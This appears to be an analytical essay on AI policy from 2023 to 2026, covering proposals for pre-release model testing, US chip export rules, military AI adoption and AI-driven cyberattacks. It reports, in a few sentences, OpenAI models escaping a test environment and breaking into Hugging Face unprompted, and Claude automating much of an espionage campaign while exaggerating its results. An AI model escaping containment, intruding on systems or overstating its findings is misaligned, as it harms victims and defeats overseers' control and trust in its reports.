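In the United States, Mallaby wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release, much as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Its staff would try to make the model help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the flooding of a city from a dam. If they succeeded, the company couldn't release the model. He calls this "perfectly simple". He rejects the view that software is impossible to regulate, because regulators can find the data centres.

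The principle is simple enough, and compulsory tests would at least treat every company alike. The details are harder than he allows:

- **Dual use.** A model that finds security flaws helps the people fixing them as well as the people exploiting them. A ban on any model that finds them would rule out most good coding models, so the agency would have to judge safeguards and users too.
- **Time.** Drug trials often take six years or more, while AI companies replace their best models every few months. The agency would need to work in weeks, with staff whom the companies would also like to hire.
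- **Models still in the lab.** In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, as Mallaby himself recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. A test just before release would come too late for an accident like that.
- **Foreign models.** An American agency can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing its weights, which is why Mallaby needs the agreement with China as well.

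The Hugging Face case also complicates his view of Chinese models, because the company used one to work out what had happened.

Sullivan, too, wants standard evaluations before release, although his essay doesn't say they should be compulsory. He argues that safety rules will speed up adoption, because businesses and officials hesitate to use systems they don't trust. If he is right, part of Mallaby's trilemma no longer holds.

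Mallaby criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations. He credits Biden's officials with taking AI seriously before ChatGPT came out, but says they settled for voluntary measures and lacked the political will for more. That is a little harsh, since Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report safety test results for the largest models, though it gave the government no power to block a release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Mallaby overstates the effect when he says this left "zero building blocks for regulation", since the government kept its AI testing institute under a new name.

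Mallaby blames this neglect for what happened to Mythos. By his account, the Trump administration realized in April 2026 that the model could attack the financial system, and took control of who could use it, which for a long time was almost nobody. The administration then allowed a broader release, changed its mind and told Anthropic to withdraw the model, while leaving alone a similarly powerful one from OpenAI. Elsewhere in the interview, he says the government objected only to foreigners using Mythos, and Anthropic responded by shutting it off for everyone. This second version is more specific, and makes the withdrawal partly Anthropic's decision. In both versions, the company had no published standard to meet, which is the strongest part of his case for a regular testing agency.

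Since August 2025 the EU has required developers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety plans. Neither rule makes companies wait for official approval. A federal licence looks unlikely under Trump, whose officials, according to Mallaby, took office wanting to be "totally laissez-faire".

### Chip policy at the end of 2026

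Trump has both tightened and loosened controls on chips. When he approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in December 2025, he asked for 25 per cent of the revenue for the US government but for nothing on proliferation. That should bother Mallaby as much as Sullivan, because it gave up leverage in exchange for money. Bresnick (2026) argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that China's restrictions on rare earths frightened Washington into a truce that may lose the US its long-term advantage.

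In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on China's indirect access to advanced chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting time on them in data centres abroad. The new rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires suppliers to have a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Suppliers also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will pass them on. American-owned customers in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

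This is a partial return to an approach that Trump had rejected. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) recounts that his administration scrapped Biden's plan for worldwide chip controls in May 2025, and that his adviser David Sacks complained the plan had restricted the spread of American technology. A scandal seems to have contributed to the change. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to revelations about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026), the revelations included a relationship with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy. Nvidia had reinstated him by 23 November.

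John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That claim depends on whether the H200 counts as one of the "most advanced" chips. Nine days later, *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (The Steady State and Jenkins, 2026) still accused the administration of helping China catch up.

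## AI in war and cyberattack, 2023 to 2026

Washington restricts chip sales partly to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military. Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Obama, worried more about whether the American military would manage to use it. She discussed this with Kate Brannen in *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* (2023), an episode released on 30 November, five weeks after Foreign Affairs published Flournoy's essay on the subject.

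In *AI Is Already at War*, Flournoy (2023) rejects the pause on AI development that some researchers wanted that year. She thinks a pause is impossible because the mathematics is public and the skills have spread, and unwise because China would keep developing AI. In her view, the first military to adopt AI at scale will make decisions faster, keep its networks running under attack and control swarms of drones.

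Many of Flournoy's examples are mundane, such as software that predicts when a fighter jet will need maintenance. A more ambitious one is a language model trained on Xi Jinping's speeches and intelligence reports about him. Analysts could ask it when he would use force against Taiwan. She says the model would have to cite its sources and not make things up. But nobody could check its answer in advance, and officials might trust it too much. Flournoy discloses more about her interests in the essay than the magazine does in its show notes. She had advised Shield AI, which made the drone in her opening example, and still advised Rhombus Power, whose software helps track nuclear missiles.

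### Buying AI quickly and safely

Flournoy blames much of the delay on the Pentagon buying software the way it buys submarines. Officials spend years writing detailed requirements, and Congress ties the money to particular programmes, so a tool that appears in 2023 may have to wait for the 2025 budget. She wants officials to describe a problem, set common standards and let companies compete to solve it. She also wants Congress to let officials move money from failing projects to promising ones, and the Pentagon to train specialist buyers and promote them for delivering quickly.

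The Pentagon also has too few people who can judge what it is buying. Flournoy proposes a digital corps modelled on the Army Medical Corps, a part-time reserve of technology workers, and an academy offering free degrees in return for five years of government service. For testing, she wants suppliers to disclose where their training data came from, and the Pentagon to check that its users and developers fully understand how a model behaves.

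She calls the combination "responsible speed". If an AI weapon kills civilians, she argues, soldiers will stop trusting the technology and Congress may ban it, so careful testing prevents a longer delay later. Her argument is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when a useful system fails her standard. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so applying the standard strictly would rule out most of the AI the Pentagon has adopted since.

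The Pentagon was still slow to use AI two years later. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, thought the department had historically underused AI.

### Salt Typhoon and preparation for war

Chinese cyberattacks, which Flournoy mentioned as one danger among several, were the whole subject of Anne Neuberger's interview, released on 18 September 2025. Neuberger was the top cybersecurity official on the National Security Council in 2024, when the US government discovered the intrusion known as Salt Typhoon. Hackers whom officials linked to the Chinese government had got into major American phone networks and stayed there, in some cases for years. In *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, Neuberger says they copied conversations and built the ability to track intelligence officers and law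 enforcement agents across the country. She thinks officials will almost certainly never know the full extent of the intrusion.

Neuberger considered Salt Typhoon worse than the routine spying governments do on each other's communications because China was also gaining positions it could use in a war. The clearest evidence of this comes from a separate campaign, Volt Typhoon. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies, and had kept some of that access for at least five years. Water companies have few secrets worth stealing, so the hackers probably wanted to be able to disrupt them. The Foreign Affairs show notes blur the two campaigns and name only Salt Typhoon.

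In The Bulwark's *The Hack Is Coming From Inside the House* (2025), Neuberger discussed the damage China could do to Americans' everyday lives during a crisis. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan might have to consider blackouts at home.

Neuberger's claim that China is winning is harder to assess, because American hacking is secret too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency, where she worked for years, had broken into Huawei's servers. She may know of American successes that she can't mention. Such successes wouldn't make American water companies any harder to hack, though they might deter China from attacking them.

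Neuberger warned that AI was raising the risk of an attack that could paralyse the country. She has also argued for using AI in defence, for example by building simulated copies of power and water systems where engineers can look for weaknesses.

Two months after the episode, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model for espionage. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about thirty targets. Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded and that Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) gives more weight to Anthropic's own use of AI to detect and stop the campaign. Anthropic could do this only because the hackers used its service rather than an open-weight model on their own computers.

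### Scharre on cheap weapons

Neuberger feared that China could get around the American military by attacking civilian power and water supplies. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, thinks that much weaker enemies can now seriously damage the military itself. Kurtz-Phelan interviewed him for *The End of American Military Dominance?*, released on 16 July 2026.

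*Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, 2026), the essay behind the interview, begins with the 39-day war against Iran that started on 28 February. American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 6,600 missiles and drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, and kept its hold on the Strait of Hormuz.

His main point is about cost. Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, and the defenders often shot it down with something far more expensive. His prices give these ratios:

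| Interceptor | Price | Compared with a $35,000 drone | Compared with a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |

The cost ratios leave out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $4 million missile is worth firing to save a $300 million radar plane. Running out of interceptors is the bigger problem, since the United States used about half its Patriots and 50 to 80 per cent of its longer-range THAAD interceptors, and will need years to replace them.

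Ukraine has shown what a smaller country can do with cheap weapons. It makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. It sank 13 Russian ships in two years with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. Drones now cause most Russian casualties, and many can fly the last few hundred metres to a target by themselves if jamming cuts them off from their pilot. Scharre expects swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate among themselves while commanders direct the swarm as a whole.

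The Iran war supports his case about drones less well than the Ukraine war does. Missiles caused the most expensive American losses he lists, a radar plane and damage to five refuelling aircraft, and Iran's hold on the strait depends heavily on geography. But cheap drone swarms caused the worst damage to the infrastructure of America's allies in the Gulf, according to Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. Neither the missiles nor most of the drones needed advanced AI.

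### Whether AI favours the stronger side

The Americans, in contrast, used AI heavily in Iran. Palantir's Maven system combined intelligence from many sources, and officers used its language models to rank targets and plan strikes. This fits Flournoy's expectation that AI would give commanders better information and help them decide faster. AI helped the Americans, though it did not win the war, and they already had satellites, aircraft and secret intelligence, while a militia with the same model would have much less information to put into it.

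Scharre expects this edge to be brief because he thinks the two countries have "essentially technological parity" in AI. Like Buchanan and Sullivan, he thinks adoption matters more than invention. His example is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first one but fell behind Japan and the United States, partly because it gave its air force control of naval aviation. He also cites Stephen Biddle's study of land wars from 1956 to 1992, which found that the two sides' technology was on average less than three years apart.

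Flournoy would agree with Scharre about adoption, but they differ over how long the reward lasts. She expects the first large-scale adopter to gain a remarkable advantage, while he expects a small lead in a race that never ends. The record so far favours Scharre. In 2023 Flournoy hoped that large numbers of cheap drones would offset China's advantage of fighting close to home in a war over Taiwan. She pointed to Replicator, a Pentagon programme that promised thousands within two years but delivered hundreds.

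But Scharre goes too far when he writes that the United States has no discernible advantage. He also argues that running AI across a whole military takes enormous computing power, which he compares to factories in the industrial age. He therefore wants Washington to reinstate its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. If he is right about computing power, the United States has a large advantage that it can still use. Weaker forces will probably gain more from cheap drones, and richer ones from AI that needs data centres and good intelligence.

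The levelling could even help Washington in a conflict over Taiwan, where its partner is the weaker side. Cheap drone boats might damage a Chinese invasion fleet as they did Russia's navy, although China dominates the market for small drones and would have plenty of its own.

Scharre wants the Pentagon to buy cheap drones and interceptors in bulk and hide its bases better. The Pentagon has committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or roughly $3,000 each. Scharre thinks the Pentagon can move quickly when its leaders insist, because it fielded 10,000 armoured vehicles in about 18 months after Robert Gates, then defence secretary, made them a priority in 2007. Changing what officers value may be harder. The navy turned a planned carrier-based combat drone into a refuelling tanker, which Scharre says it did to protect pilots' jobs. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also doubts that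 the US military can transform itself soon, especially with physical autonomous systems.

He also wants the Pentagon to count its computing power and AI use as the navy counts ships. These counts would show who is using AI but not whether it improves their work, so he says the forces should also measure speed and accuracy.

By 2026 the Pentagon had followed much of Flournoy's advice on adopting AI quickly. It had given three million people access to language models, and a monthly board could waive internal rules that delayed adoption. But it went against her advice on safety. Flournoy had suggested that the Pentagon impose safeguards on its suppliers, but when Anthropic tried to keep its models out of domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Scharre thinks this was a mistake because it turned engineers at other companies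 against military work as well.

Combat could also become too fast for people to follow, a danger that better procurement can't fix. Scharre raised this concern when Rodriguez interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025, and he worried that nobody has a good answer for how to end a war fought at that pace.

### Easterly's warning

Cyberattacks already happen at that kind of speed. Jen Easterly, who ran the government's cyber defence agency, CISA, until January 2025, told Kurtz-Phelan on 30 July 2026 that the danger was about to get much worse. According to Foreign Affairs, she thinks people underestimate how big the threat is and how soon a real crisis could come.

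She had explained part of her reasoning to Jake Sullivan that May in Stay Tuned's *America's Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software*. A model that is very good at writing code is also very good at recognising flawed code, and America relies on a great deal of flawed code. But she was optimistic about the long term, because the same models can repair that code.

In *The end of cybersecurity?*, Easterly blames the market for insecure software, because companies save money by selling it and their customers pay for the break-ins. Much of the code that runs essential services is decades old, and rewriting it used to cost too much. AI could make that affordable, so she wants government, large companies and investors to change the incentives and start repairs before attackers get better tools.

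The plan is more hopeful than Neuberger's, since good software would stop criminals as well as Chinese spies. But software companies have little reason to pay for it unless customers demand it or the law makes them liable. At CISA, Easterly relied mainly on companies' voluntary pledges to build safer products. The agency has since lost about a third of its staff.

Events have supported her view of what the technology can do. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed six months later was nearly fully automated, although people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to. CyberScoop (2026) describes the newest models as equal to the best human hackers.

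The evidence for an imminent crisis is weaker. The campaign against thirty targets was spying, and it shut nothing down. A few days after Easterly's interview, GBH (2026) covered attacks on American water systems, which the United States suspected Iran of carrying out. But hackers linked to Iran had already broken into a Pennsylvania water authority in 2023, before AI could have helped them much. Attacks like these support her complaint about weak systems more than her forecast about AI.

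### Attackers and defenders

Attackers need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. But a software company can search its own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collected nine arguments for each side, and another 48 about cyber conflict in general, and concluded that no single answer covers them all.

CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that AI could transform American defences by finding weaknesses, spotting attacks and restoring systems at machine speed, if government and industry coordinate before China can use similar models against them.

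Finding software flaws may no longer be the hardest part of cybersecurity. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects a return to the early 2000s, when attackers mostly relied on widespread flaws. In January 2003, the investment bank where he worked on the security team disconnected from the internet for a week because of the SQL Slammer worm. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that the worm exploited six months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

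AI can write a fix in minutes, but a hospital or water company still has to test it, find a time to shut down the system and sometimes replace equipment that nobody supports any more. Large cloud companies can do this quickly and may well end up safer than before. Small utilities probably face the worst few years, because attackers will get better tools long before the utilities get more staff.
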